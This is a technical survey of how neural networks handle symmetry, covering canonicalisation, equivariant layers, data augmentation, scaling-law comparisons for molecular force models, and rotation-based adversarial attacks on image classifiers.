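Canonicalisation needs only one network evaluation. *Switchable Lightweight Anti-Symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (Suen and Alonso, 2023) applied it to Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The program generates the eight versions of a position, writes each as a list of numbers, and keeps the list that comes last in dictionary order. The network evaluates that version, and the program maps the policy back to the original orientation. Since all eight versions lead to the same list, the value is exactly invariant. The extra work made each move in self-play 10.8 percent slower, or about 5 percent in a faster implementation.

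The same method works for larger symmetry groups. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that computes all 24 rotations of a Rubik's cube and picks one by a fixed rule. This makes the program's value estimate invariant to these rotations without changing the network.

The main weakness is that a small change to the board can flip the chosen orientation. Suppose the board is a row of five points, and 1 marks a stone. The row 1 0 0 1 0 is larger than its mirror image, 0 1 0 0 1, so the program leaves it unchanged. If a player adds a stone at the right-hand end, the row becomes 1 0 0 1 1. Its mirror image, 1 1 0 0 1, is larger, so the program flips the row. The old stones are now in different positions in the network's input, and any flaw in the network that depends on orientation can change the value.

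Jumps matter more for molecules. A program might turn each molecule so that the atom farthest from the centre lies in a fixed direction. If two atoms are almost equally far away, a tiny vibration can change which one is farthest. The whole molecule then turns by a large angle, and the predicted energy may jump. A program that calculates forces from the slope of the energy can't use a prediction that jumps.

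Some data also lack an obvious standard orientation. Wang, Walters and Yu (2020), in *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, give the example of fluid flow, where it isn't clear how to rotate samples so that they line up.

### Building the symmetry into each layer

An equivariant architecture relies on a simple fact. If layers f₁ and f₂ are both equivariant, then

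f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x))

so the two together are equivariant as well, and the same holds for any number of layers.

The simplest way to get such layers is to make each filter symmetric, as Clark and Storkey did. Carroll (2020), in *Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, shows that for a three-by-three filter to be symmetric under quarter turns, the four corner weights must be equal, and so must the four edge weights, which leaves three free weights out of nine. Such a filter can count the stones around a point, but it can't distinguish a stone on the left from one above. Carroll expects such networks to have trouble recognising lines, edges and particular arrangements of pieces.

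A group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, avoids this restriction. It keeps asymmetric filters and uses each one in every orientation. (The name refers to the symmetry group.)

In an example with quarter turns, a three-by-three board has three stones: one at the centre, one directly to its left and one directly below it. The filter adds the values at a point and at its right-hand neighbour. The layer then subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0, so the output is 1 wherever a stone has another stone directly to its right. Three successive quarter turns of the filter give versions that detect a stone above, to the left and below. The layer stores the four results in separate orientation channels. The table shows where each channel contains a 1, before and after a counterclockwise quarter turn of the board.

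| Orientation channel | Looks for a stone with another | Original board | Turned board |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | to its right | left | centre |
| North | above it | bottom | bottom |
| West | to its left | centre | right |
| South | below it | centre | centre |

The turn moves the left point to the bottom and the bottom point to the right. It also moves each result to the next channel. For example, the East channel's result at the left becomes the North channel's result at the bottom. The turn loses no information, and the layer's output changes in a completely predictable way.

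The next layer has to follow the same rule. Its filter covers all four channels as well as the neighbouring points. Suppose it detects a bend by adding the West and South channels at the same point and subtracting 1. On the original board, this gives 1 at the centre, where a stone has neighbours to the left and below. To make the next version of the filter, the layer turns the filter's grid and moves each weight to the next channel, so that the new version adds South and East. This version gives 1 at the centre of the turned board. If the layer turned only the grid, all four versions would add West and South, and the layer would miss the bend on the turned board.

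The last step, pooling, removes the orientation channels. To output a value, the network can take the largest number over all points and channels, which is 1 for both boards. To output a policy, it adds the four channels at each point, and the resulting grid rotates with the board.

Pooling has to come late. If the network added the four channels after the first layer, it would keep only the number of neighbours at each point. The centre would get 2 for both a bend and three stones in a straight line.

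### Weights and computation

An ordinary layer with three-by-three filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and does that many multiplications at each point. A group convolution for quarter turns with the same number of channels makes its 64 output channels from 16 filters, each used in four orientations. It has 9 × 64 × 16 = 9,216 weights, a quarter as many, but it uses each weight four times at each point. Both layers therefore do the same number of multiplications, about 13.3 million on a 19-by-19 board.

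Keeping all 36,864 weights allows 32 filters in four orientations, which gives 128 channels. The layer then does 147,456 multiplications per point, four times as many as the ordinary layer. Using all eight symmetries of the Go board either cuts the number of weights by a factor of eight or, if the number of weights is kept the same, multiplies the computation by eight.

Carroll's *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (2020) extends the approach to layers of any type. The network copies the input once for each symmetry, applies every layer in each orientation while reordering the copies, and sums the copies at the end. This also works with fully connected layers and with connections that bypass a layer.

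AlphaZero's chess policy output consists of 73 eight-by-eight planes, most of which stand for a direction and distance of movement. Reflecting the planes changes the square a piece starts from but not the direction it moves in, so the network must also swap each plane with the one for the mirrored direction.

### Rotations by any angle

Steerable networks build filters from a few patterns that can be combined to produce every orientation, since a network can't keep a separate channel for each of infinitely many angles. For example, the rate at which brightness changes in direction θ is cos θ times the horizontal rate plus sin θ times the vertical rate. Two filters therefore cover all directions, and when the image rotates, their outputs change like the two coordinates of a rotating arrow.

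Tensor-based networks, which are common in models of molecules, apply this idea in three dimensions. They assign each feature a type based on how it changes when the input is rotated. Domina and colleagues used the same types to analyse the molecular model PET. The networks combine features only through operations whose outputs also have a definite type. For example, a number times a vector gives a vector, and the dot product of two vectors gives a number.

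Ordinary activation functions break rotation symmetry. ReLU, for example, replaces negative coordinates with 0, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by a quarter turn gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two outputs have different lengths, so neither is a rotation of the other. A network can avoid this by scaling the whole vector by a factor that depends only on its length.

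Each input to an equivariant network has to be labeled correctly according to how it transforms. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) explains that an equivariant architecture loses its symmetry if its inputs don't transform in the way its layers are designed to handle, for instance if a program supplies the coordinates of an arrow as three unrelated numbers.

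### Why an equivariant network gains nothing from augmentation

Wang, Walters and Yu prove that an equivariant network learns the same thing from a transformed example as from the original. Suppose that the network f is equivariant for every setting of its weights θ, and that the loss is unchanged when output and target turn together. Then

L(f(gx), gy) = L(g f(x), gy) = L(f(x), y)

The first step uses the network's equivariance and the second uses the property of the loss. The two losses are equal for every θ, so they also have the same gradient, the list of slopes that determines how training changes each weight. Adding the rotated example therefore has the same effect as counting the original twice.

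The result applies only to the symmetries the network has, so a network built for quarter turns can still learn from reflected boards. The result also covers averaging and canonicalisation if the program uses them during training, since both make the combined system equivariant for every setting of the weights. With canonicalisation, the network receives the same input for a board and its transformed copy.

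For an ordinary network the two gradients usually differ, which is why augmentation can teach it something.

### Symmetry from an average of many networks

Augmentation does produce exact symmetry in one idealised case, when fully connected networks are averaged over all possible random starting weights. Any set of starting weights can be rearranged into an equally likely set whose network treats the turned board exactly as the first network treats the original. If training uses all the transformed copies, this relation holds throughout training, because turning the training set only changes the order of its examples. Neither network is symmetric, but their asymmetries cancel in the average.

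Gerken and Kessel prove this for infinitely wide networks that minimise squared error. In that limit, the average prediction after training time t is

μₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y

X and Y are the training inputs and targets, η is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix. Θ measures how similar two inputs are, in a way that the architecture fixes in advance. Written without arguments, Θ is the matrix of similarities among the training inputs.

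The proof for a fully connected network and an invariant target relies on the similarity between two inputs staying the same when both are turned. Comparing gx with the training set is therefore the same as comparing x with the training set turned the other way. Under full augmentation, that turned set is the original set in a different order. Equivalent examples have the same target, so reordering them doesn't affect the result, and μₜ(gx) = μₜ(x).

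The theorem holds at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. If one orientation is missing from the training set, the second step fails. Real ensembles have a limited number of networks, each of limited width, so they keep some equivariance error, although Gerken and Kessel found that even small ensembles were fairly consistent. For Go, an ensemble of eight networks takes as much computation to run as averaging one network over eight orientations, but it needs eight training runs and is only approximately equivariant. Its advantage is that disagreement among the networks gives an estimate of uncertainty.

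*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) shows how to get a similar result from a single training run. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over weights instead of one set of weights. Under mild conditions, this distribution stays symmetric throughout training if it initially gives symmetry-related weight settings the same probability and training uses full augmentation. The average prediction is then exactly equivariant.

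In practice the program averages over a sample of T weight settings. The bound on the equivariance error includes a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving that term takes four times as many samples. If the initial distribution lacks the symmetry, that matters less with more data. Dong and colleagues also tried three ways of making the distribution more symmetric during training, and one improved both consistency and accuracy in image classification.

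### How exact symmetry gets lost

A single layer can break the symmetry of an equivariant architecture, and downsampling layers, which shrink a grid by keeping only some of its points, often do. Suppose a layer keeps every second column, starting from the left. On a 19-column Go board, it keeps columns 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and a left-right reflection maps this set of columns to itself. On an eight-column chessboard, it keeps columns 1, 3, 5 and 7, which the reflection maps to columns 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the next layer receives information from different squares when the position is reflected.

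Downsampling also damages shift equivariance. Carroll's dissertation cites measurements by Zhang in which moving a photograph by one pixel changed the predictions of two well-known classifiers by more than 90 percent. Blurring the grid before downsampling reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Zero-padding breaks shift equivariance but preserves quarter-turn equivariance if all four sides get the same amount. Padding only the right and bottom edges breaks both. Constants that a layer adds at each point can also make the output depend on orientation. Maddison and colleagues used a separate constant for every point in their Go network, so they made the constants symmetric too when they tested symmetric filters.

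On a pixel grid, only quarter turns and reflections map every pixel exactly onto another. For other angles, Wang, Walters and Yu promise equivariance only up to the error that the grid introduces. A finished network is therefore worth testing even if its design is correct in theory. Carroll did this with random inputs for several symmetry groups and found no difference larger than 10⁻¹³, which is consistent with rounding.

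### Positions that require a choice

Exact equivariance creates a difficulty when the input is itself symmetric. If a symmetry s leaves the position x unchanged, an equivariant network must satisfy

f(x) = f(sx) = s f(x)

so its output is at least as symmetric as its input. On an empty Go board, this is harmless for a policy, because the program can pick one of the equally likely corner points at random. But a network that had to return a single pair of coordinates could return only the centre of the board, the one point that all eight symmetries leave in place.

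Lawrence, Xie and Smidt (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems*, distinguish two causes. If only one of the matching answers is right, the input lacks information that the developer must add, and the gradient of the loss can indicate what kind. If all of them are right, the model should represent them all or choose among them at random.

*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) gives a method for choosing among symmetric answers. The network receives a random object b along with x and is equivariant in the pair, so f(sx, sb) = s f(x, b). When s leaves x unchanged, applying s to b therefore applies s to the answer. The object must have no symmetry of its own. In Go, b could be a mark on a point that the board's eight symmetries send to eight different points. A mark on a diagonal wouldn't be enough on an empty board, because reflecting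 the board across that diagonal leaves the mark in place, and the network still couldn't choose between two moves that mirror each other across it.

Canonicalisation avoids most symmetry violations by converting each position to a standard form before the network evaluates it. The program writes out every transformed version of the board as a list and uses the transformation that gives the largest one. When a position is symmetric, several transformations produce the same largest list, and the program uses whichever it finds first. The network may then rate one of two equivalent moves higher, and the other higher when the board is rotated, which is a harmless violation.

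Ties also affect search. *Equivariant MuZero* (2023) studies MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the rules, and proves that tree search is equivariant if all the networks it uses are. If the visit counts and average values for a rotated board match those for the original before a round of search, the search on the rotated board follows the rotated path and updates the corresponding entries, so these statistics still match after the round. But in a symmetric position, equivalent moves have equal scores, so the search needs another rule to choose which to try first.

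### Trials in board games

Blair built an exactly symmetric Go network in 2009. Some of its hidden units kept their values when the board was turned, some changed sign, and others came in pairs that exchanged values. Because symmetric connections shared weights, the network had 714 free weights for 2,310 connections at each point. It trained for five days on 860,000 games against itself on a 9-by-9 board.

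On a server for 19-by-19 games between programs, the network had a rating of about 850, near the bottom, and looking up to five moves ahead didn't help. One cause was that the network gave hopeless liberties a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming an eye. A long, snaking chain could have so many of these liberties that their combined chances made it look safe. After Blair changed how the inputs summarised liberties and retrained the network, its rating with five-move lookahead rose to about 1,050. Blair didn't test a network without the symmetry, so the ratings don't show how much the symmetry helped.

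Trials in Go compared networks with and without symmetric filters. The filters improved the accuracy of Clark and Storkey's medium-sized network in predicting expert moves by nearly two percentage points. For Maddison and colleagues, they raised accuracy from 43.3 to 44.3 percent with three layers, but with six layers accuracy was 49.4 percent with the filters and 49.6 percent without. Larger networks may learn the symmetry well enough on their own, or the restriction on their filters may cancel the benefit. Unlike Clark and Storkey, Maddison and colleagues also trained on random orientations, so their networks had less to gain from the filters.

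Carroll tested the more flexible kind of architecture on checkers, using nearly a million positions from 22,000 tournament games. Ten-layer networks with left-right symmetry predicted the players' moves better than ordinary networks with similar numbers of weights, across a wide range of sizes. The symmetric networks took 20 to 80 percent longer to train.

However, the choice of symmetry is questionable. Checkers uses only the dark squares, and reflecting an eight-by-eight board moves every piece to a light one, so the reflected positions never occur in play. The networks probably benefited from recognising small patterns and their mirror images in different parts of the board.

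Carroll's other design treated the board as a network of connected squares. It was also equivariant, but it predicted only about 5.3 percent of moves, fewer than picking legal moves at random would. Each square received information only from its immediate neighbours, which made it hard to detect whether the square beyond an enemy piece was free for a capture.

Suen and Alonso compared canonicalisation with augmentation on an eight-by-eight Gomoku board, first by training networks to find winning moves in artificial positions. Networks trained with canonicalisation reached two target levels of loss 95 and 71 percent faster, using an eighth as many training examples. The best networks from each method had about the same loss. The missing examples were only transformed copies, so canonicalisation didn't reduce the number of original positions needed. With 2,516 or fewer positions, training failed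 with canonicalisation but still worked with augmentation on eight versions of each position.

In self-play, canonicalisation showed no advantage over augmentation. Its best network won 26 of 30 test games and augmentation's won 28, a difference that could easily be chance. Canonicalisation needed 3,000 training games to reach a win rate that augmentation first reached after 1,250. Suen and Alonso note that adjusting the network took 1 to 2 percent of the training time, so even a large speed-up there would save little time. They also suspect that canonicalisation needed different training settings.

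### The five methods compared

In the table, n is the number of symmetries, such as eight for a Go board.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Remaining problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | None for a single network | Little per training step with one random version per example; none in use | Violations on unfamiliar inputs and omitted orientations |
| Penalty in the loss | None | About double per training step; none in use | Small violations; a strong penalty can reduce accuracy |
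| Test-time averaging | Exact over the full orbit | n evaluations per input | Random variation if the program averages too few versions |
| Canonicalisation | Exact, except for the choice between equivalent moves | One evaluation, plus generating and comparing n versions | Jumps between similar inputs; some data have no natural orientation |
| Equivariant architecture | Exact if every layer and input respects the symmetry | The same computation with 1/n of the weights, or n times the computation with the same weights | Padding and downsampling can break it; it can't choose between equivalent moves |

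## Whether to build a symmetry in or let the network learn it

A laboratory with millions of training examples for predicting the forces on atoms can use an equivariant architecture, or it can train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the examples and accept small violations of rotational symmetry. The better choice depends largely on how quickly each kind of network improves with more data and computing power. Most of the evidence comes from physics and chemistry, where rotation is an exact symmetry and researchers have trained both kinds of network at scale.

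### The case for learning it

People who favour learning symmetries from data often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise it in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), models with built-in knowledge of a problem, such as its symmetries, often do worse in the long run than general models that learn the same structure in training.

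AlphaFold 3 is DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind. Its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and chose an ordinary network with data augmentation, according to *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024). The program's success shows that built-in symmetry isn't necessary for excellent results on a geometric task, but it leaves open how well an equivariant version would have done with the same effort.

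Exact symmetry also requires extra computation. Equivariant networks for molecules sort their features by angular order λ, a whole number that describes how finely a quantity varies with direction. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues explain in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) that the simplest way of combining these features takes computation proportional to the sixth power of the highest order, so doubling that order multiplies the computation by 64. Faster methods exist, but designers still rarely go above order 4.

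This limit can prevent a network from reaching the right answer. If an atom's neighbours form a perfect octahedron, the components of orders 1, 2 and 3 that describe them are all zero. A network that stops at order 3 can't build higher orders by multiplying these components together, because the products are also zero.

Abbott and colleagues tested this on slightly disordered gold crystals, in which the surroundings of each atom are nearly octahedral. They fitted the equivariant model MACE to one crystal of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. When MACE had to build a component from lower-order features, it could fit the training crystal but often did no better on the others than predicting zero. PET, the transformer without built-in rotational symmetry, handled every order up to 6, except for one small version that failed at order 6. MACE also succeeded when its features included all the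 orders it needed, but a PET model of the same size was then 1.7 times faster.

### The case for building it in

Brehmer and colleagues describe learning as narrowing down a set of possible functions. An ordinary network starts with almost all functions, while an equivariant one starts with only those that have the symmetry. The equivariant network keeps this advantage even with unlimited data, because the ordinary network still needs training steps to rule out the asymmetric functions. It is an empirical question whether the advantage is large enough to matter and whether it lasts as models grow.

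In their own test, networks predicted how solid objects move as they fall and collide. Each scene had 3 to 10 objects with surfaces made of small triangles. Each network received the objects' positions at two successive moments and predicted their positions at the next. Gravity singles out one direction, so they supplied that direction as an input that rotates with the scene, which makes the symmetry exact. They compared a standard transformer with a similar one that is equivariant under shifts, rotations and reflections.

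One set of experiments fixed the training compute at 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant network did far better than the ordinary one. Data augmentation closed this gap when training passed through the examples thousands of times, because each pass showed the scenes in new orientations. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still did better.

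The other experiments used practically unlimited data and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. The best loss L that each network could reach with C operations followed a power law:

ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's at every compute budget. The ordinary network would need about 13 times as much compute (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its loss.

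The ratio of the losses falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and the fitted curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the results are equally compatible with a constant ratio.

Counting operations also overstates the equivariant network's advantage. Its many small operations use the hardware inefficiently, and Brehmer and colleagues found that models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. If the equivariant network took ten times as long per operation, most of the 13-fold saving would disappear. Better software could recover some of the lost speed.

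### Why the exponent matters

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger effect in molecules. They trained four types of network to predict energies and forces, using 34 million molecules. One type had no built-in rotational symmetry. EGNN represents geometry with arrows, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms at once, and eSEN uses features of higher angular order. Each type followed a power law

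L = F / C^γ

where C is the compute in units of 10¹⁵ operations. The last three columns of the table apply the fitted formula to three budgets.

| Network | F | γ | Loss at C = 100 | C = 10,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.928 | 0.142 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| EGNN | 0.775 | 0.173 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.071 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.488 | 0.255 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
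| eSEN | 0.703 | 0.403 | 0.11 | 0.017 | 0.0027 |

If two networks differ only in F, the ratio of their losses is the same at every budget, and the weaker one can match the other with a fixed multiple of its compute. If they differ in γ, the ratio grows with compute. The unconstrained network's loss is 4.4 times eSEN's at C = 100, 15 times at 10,000 and 49 times at 1,000,000. Halving the loss takes about 130 times as much compute for the unconstrained network and less than 6 times for eSEN. To match eSEN, the unconstrained network would need about 34,000 times as much compute at C = 100 and 160 million times as much at C = 10,000.

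Those last figures are also a reason for caution, because they hold only if the power laws continue indefinitely and the loss can fall to zero. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained models small enough to fit on one graphics processor, so the right-hand column is an extrapolation. But their main finding doesn't depend on counting operations, because the curves also got steeper in the same order when they measured training time.

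The exponents for data and model size followed the same pattern. As the amount of data grew, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.31 for the unconstrained network and 0.75 for eSEN. As the number of weights grew, the exponents were 0.28 and 0.82.

Symmetry is probably only part of the explanation. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. These networks also differ in how much geometric detail their features can express. Raising the highest angular order in eSEN from 2 to 4 improved its exponent, although both versions have the same symmetry. The difference between the unconstrained network and EGNN better isolates what symmetry contributes, and it is small. The ratio of their losses grows from 1.4 to 1.8 as compute rises 10,000-fold, which is much closer to the roughly constant gap that Brehmer and colleagues found.

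The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only message-passing networks, which pass information between neighbouring atoms, because ordinary transformers became unstable when scaled up. Several of the strongest unconstrained models, including PET, rely on attention. A fair test of the bitter lesson would need the same scaling curves for these attention-based models.

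The size of the effect also lacks a theoretical explanation. Built-in symmetry reduces the number of dimensions a model has to learn, but a molecule of n atoms has 3n coordinates and rotations account for only three dimensions. For a molecule of 20 atoms, removing three dimensions out of 60 shouldn't change the exponent so much.

### What augmentation can make up for

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained on 1 percent of their data for 100 passes. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted without augmentation, and its loss stopped following the power law. Augmentation restored the earlier exponent of about 0.14. Rotated copies therefore worked as well as new molecules, which agrees with the rigid-body experiments. But they didn't make the curve steeper, and the gap to eSEN kept growing. Averaging over rotated inputs at test time lowered the unconstrained network's loss by a constant factor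 but also left the exponent unchanged.

Adding a symmetry loss did not help. For each molecule, the network also had to predict the right answers for five rotated copies, so each training step took six times as much compute. The exponent relating loss to compute stayed the same, so for the same amount of compute the loss was about 1.3 times higher than without the extra term.

This is weaker evidence against symmetry penalties than it seems. The extra term compares the output on each rotated copy with the right answer, which amounts to data augmentation. It doesn't directly penalise disagreement between the network's own outputs. TransIP's penalty on inner features did improve accuracy considerably, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that other symmetry losses might scale differently.

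### Unconstrained models of molecules

The models that chemists use complicate the argument for built-in symmetry. Abbott and colleagues trained PET to predict several properties that change with orientation, including dipole moments, the magnetic shielding of atomic nuclei, and electron densities. As they enlarged the network from 2.8 million to 64.9 million weights, its accuracy generally rose and its equivariance error generally fell. When they averaged the predictions of N separately trained networks, the equivariance error fell further, in proportion to 1/√N.

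For dipole moments and polarisabilities (a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule), a mid-sized PET model was faster and more accurate than a released equivariant model, MACE-MDP. Part of the speedup came from lower numerical precision. For electron densities, PET needed about a third of the compute per atom of the equivariant model NequIP-L and could handle 14 times as many atoms on one graphics processor. It was also more accurate, but it had trained on a better-chosen version of the target, so the improvement wasn't all due to the architecture. These comparisons are between finished models trained on different data with different settings, so they can't show which kind of model would improve faster with more compute.

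In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) measured what unconstrained models give up. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* tests 64 models of atomic energies and forces against rules that the true energy must obey, so it needs no reference answers. To test rotation, they turned a cluster of 13 atoms in eight random ways and recorded ΔE, the average change in energy, and ΔF, the average mismatch in the forces after turning them back. The score is

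exp[−(ΔE / 0.001 eV + ΔF / 0.001 eV/Å)]

so a perfectly symmetric model scores 1. Most models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and many reached 1.000, the limit of numerical precision. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which learn the symmetry, scored close to zero.

The division has exceptions. Two versions of EquiformerV2, which its developers describe as an equivariant transformer, scored only 0.05 and 0.02, so even a model whose design is supposed to guarantee the symmetry is worth testing. Building in one symmetry also doesn't provide another. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 for rotations but 0.04 on a test involving reflections.

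A score near zero can also come from a small violation. If ΔE is negligible and ΔF is 0.008 eV/Å, the score is 0.0003. By comparison, the most accurate model in a separate experiment by Hänseroth and Dreßler had an average force error of 0.055 eV/Å. The test shows that these models are asymmetric, but their scores are too close to zero to show whether the asymmetry is large enough to cause problems.

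### Whether the remaining error matters

Abbott and colleagues checked this for infrared and Raman spectra, which show how a molecule's vibrations interact with light. PET's spectra closely matched the reference calculations for most of 7,184 molecules. The rare bad predictions changed much more than the good ones when they rotated the molecule. In the worst case, the match between the predicted and reference spectra ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 (1 is perfect), depending on the molecule's orientation.

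Averaging over 24 orientations clearly improved only one of these spectra, though it should have repaired them all if the asymmetry had caused the errors. Most of the failures involved chemistry that was rare in the training data, where the network was both inaccurate and inconsistent. The violations were still useful as a warning. In 105 of 126 poorly predicted Raman spectra, the strong peak with the largest error was among the three that depended most on orientation, compared with 57 expected by chance.

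The result was less reassuring for electron densities. For components of order 3 and 4, the equivariance error was at least half as large as the error that remained after averaging over orientations. How much this asymmetry matters depends on what the predicted densities are used for. Energies calculated from them hardly changed under rotation, but for the most accurate models the variation in the dipole moment reached about half the total error.

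Long simulations are harder because the program applies the forces at every step, so an error that always points the same way can build up. If a model's energy for an isolated molecule varies by 0.005 eV with orientation, the molecule will favour some directions over others, when all should be equally likely. At room temperature, where the typical thermal energy is about 0.026 eV, it would be exp(−0.005/0.026) = 0.82 times as likely to point in the least favoured direction as in the most favoured one. Many such errors may average out in a liquid, where molecules tumble freely, but they may not in a crystal, where the atoms keep their orientation. Hänseroth and Dreßler explain that a false sideways stress can slowly tilt the angles of a simulated crystal whose shape is free to change.

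Neither study measured how rotational errors build up over a long simulation. Total energy has drifted in simulations with some ORB models, but probably because of a different violation. Those models predict forces directly instead of deriving them from the slope of an energy, so a molecule can gain energy by moving around a closed loop. One large PET model that derives its forces from an energy scored 0.000 for rotation but above 0.99 for agreement between energy and forces. It also did about as well as an exactly symmetric formula in simulations of roughly a thousand steps, although runs that short can reveal only large errors.

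Exact symmetry doesn't guarantee a stable simulation either. Hänseroth and Dreßler retrained all the weights of a small MACE model on 572 examples to adapt it to a sulphur compound. The retrained model kept its rotational symmetry to numerical precision and had the lowest force error of the three versions they made. But when they used it to simulate a related sulphur crystal at 300 kelvin, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. Simulations with the other two versions completed all 10,000 steps.

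### When orientation carries information

Building in a symmetry can reduce accuracy even when the right answer is perfectly symmetric. This happened on ModelNet40, whose objects come in standard orientations. Lawrence and colleagues devised a classifier test that can detect such preferred orientations without the dataset's labels. They rotate a random half of the examples, train a small network to recognise the rotated ones, and measure how far its accuracy on new examples exceeds 50 percent.

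The highest possible accuracy depends on the symmetry group. If a dataset contains only upright images and the random rotations are quarter turns, a quarter of the turned images end up upright again, and no classifier can recognise them as turned. It can therefore be right at most 87.5 percent of the time. For r distinct orientations that occur with frequencies θ₁, …, θᵣ, the limit is

1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

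On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classifier reached 86.9 percent, so nearly all the digits are upright. Training on rotated digits lowered accuracy on the original test images from 98.8 to 97.6 percent.

A high result means that some orientations are more common, but not that they help with the task. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a second test. An untrained equivariant network assigned each example an orientation, and another network predicted the answer from that orientation alone. They repeated the test on randomly rotated examples, whose orientation carries no information. For ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5 percent with the original orientations and 8.9 percent with random ones, so the original orientations carry some information about the answer. For three properties of the molecules in QM9, random rotation raised the error by only 2 to 5 percent. The standard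 positions of those molecules seem to come mostly from the software that generated them.

This helps explain why augmentation rarely hurt on the molecular data. The researchers also suggested that small clusters of atoms have weaker preferred orientations. In support of this, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3 to 65.9 percent when they cut the QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods.

The same problem can arise with text. When researchers trained a language model to generate crystals written as lists of atoms, shuffling the atoms during training made the results worse, even though their order has no physical meaning. Lawrence and colleagues later showed that a classifier could tell shuffled lists from unshuffled ones with 95 percent accuracy. The unshuffled lists evidently followed an ordering convention, which makes the next atom easier to predict.

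A network that relies on preferred orientations works only if new data follow the same convention. If the orientation carries real information, a designer can instead give the network the relevant direction as an input, as Brehmer and colleagues did with gravity. The network can then use that information and still be equivariant.

### What decides the choice

The choice depends first on whether the symmetry is exact. Rotation is an exact symmetry for an isolated molecule, and so are the eight symmetries of a Go board. Left-right reflection in chess fails while either side can castle, so a network with that symmetry built in would get some positions wrong however long it trained. Augmenting the training data with a false symmetry teaches the same mistake, but a network trained only on the original examples can learn where the symmetry holds.

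If the symmetry is exact, building it in helps most when examples are scarce and training can make only a few passes through them. With enough passes, data augmentation can provide much of the same benefit, especially if training can cover every orientation, as it can in Go.

A single comparison between small models can mislead a developer planning a large training run. The developer can instead train both kinds of network at several compute budgets and plot loss against actual training time on logarithmic axes. If the lines are parallel, the advantage is a constant factor, and faster code or predictions that take less compute may outweigh it. If the equivariant network's line is steeper, its advantage should grow in the full run. The comparison should include the best available unconstrained architecture, since a poor one would make built-in symmetry look more valuable than it is.

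The harm from a rare violation can outweigh a difference in average accuracy. A chemist who screens thousands of molecules and checks the best candidates by other means can tolerate an occasional inconsistent prediction, and can rotate the candidates to find the doubtful ones. A long simulation may have no such check between steps, and one bad force can ruin the rest of the run, so an exact guarantee of symmetry matters more there. Averaging an unconstrained model's predictions over orientations can come close to exact symmetry, but the extra evaluations at every step soon cancel the speed advantage that made the model attractive.

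## Whether symmetric networks are harder to attack

A symmetry violation that affects one input in a thousand barely lowers average accuracy, but an attacker can search for such inputs. Removing the violation stops that attack. The attacker can still change the input in other ways, and researchers disagree about whether built-in symmetry makes those other attacks harder or easier. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

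### Attacks by rotation and shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried to fool classifiers by rotating photographs up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their size. The correct label stays the same because a person would still recognise the object. The strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and succeeded if any of them produced a wrong label. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained normally and of networks also trained on random rotations and shifts. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 categories.

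| Test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, augmented | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.6% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 90.9% | 63.4% | 68.6% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 20.1% | 79.9% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| Worst of all 775 | 2.8% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

Augmentation nearly eliminated the harm from a random transformation, but many images still had at least one angle at which the network failed. On ImageNet it hardly helped against a full search for harmful transformations. Augmentation lowers only the average loss, which can be low despite rare failures.

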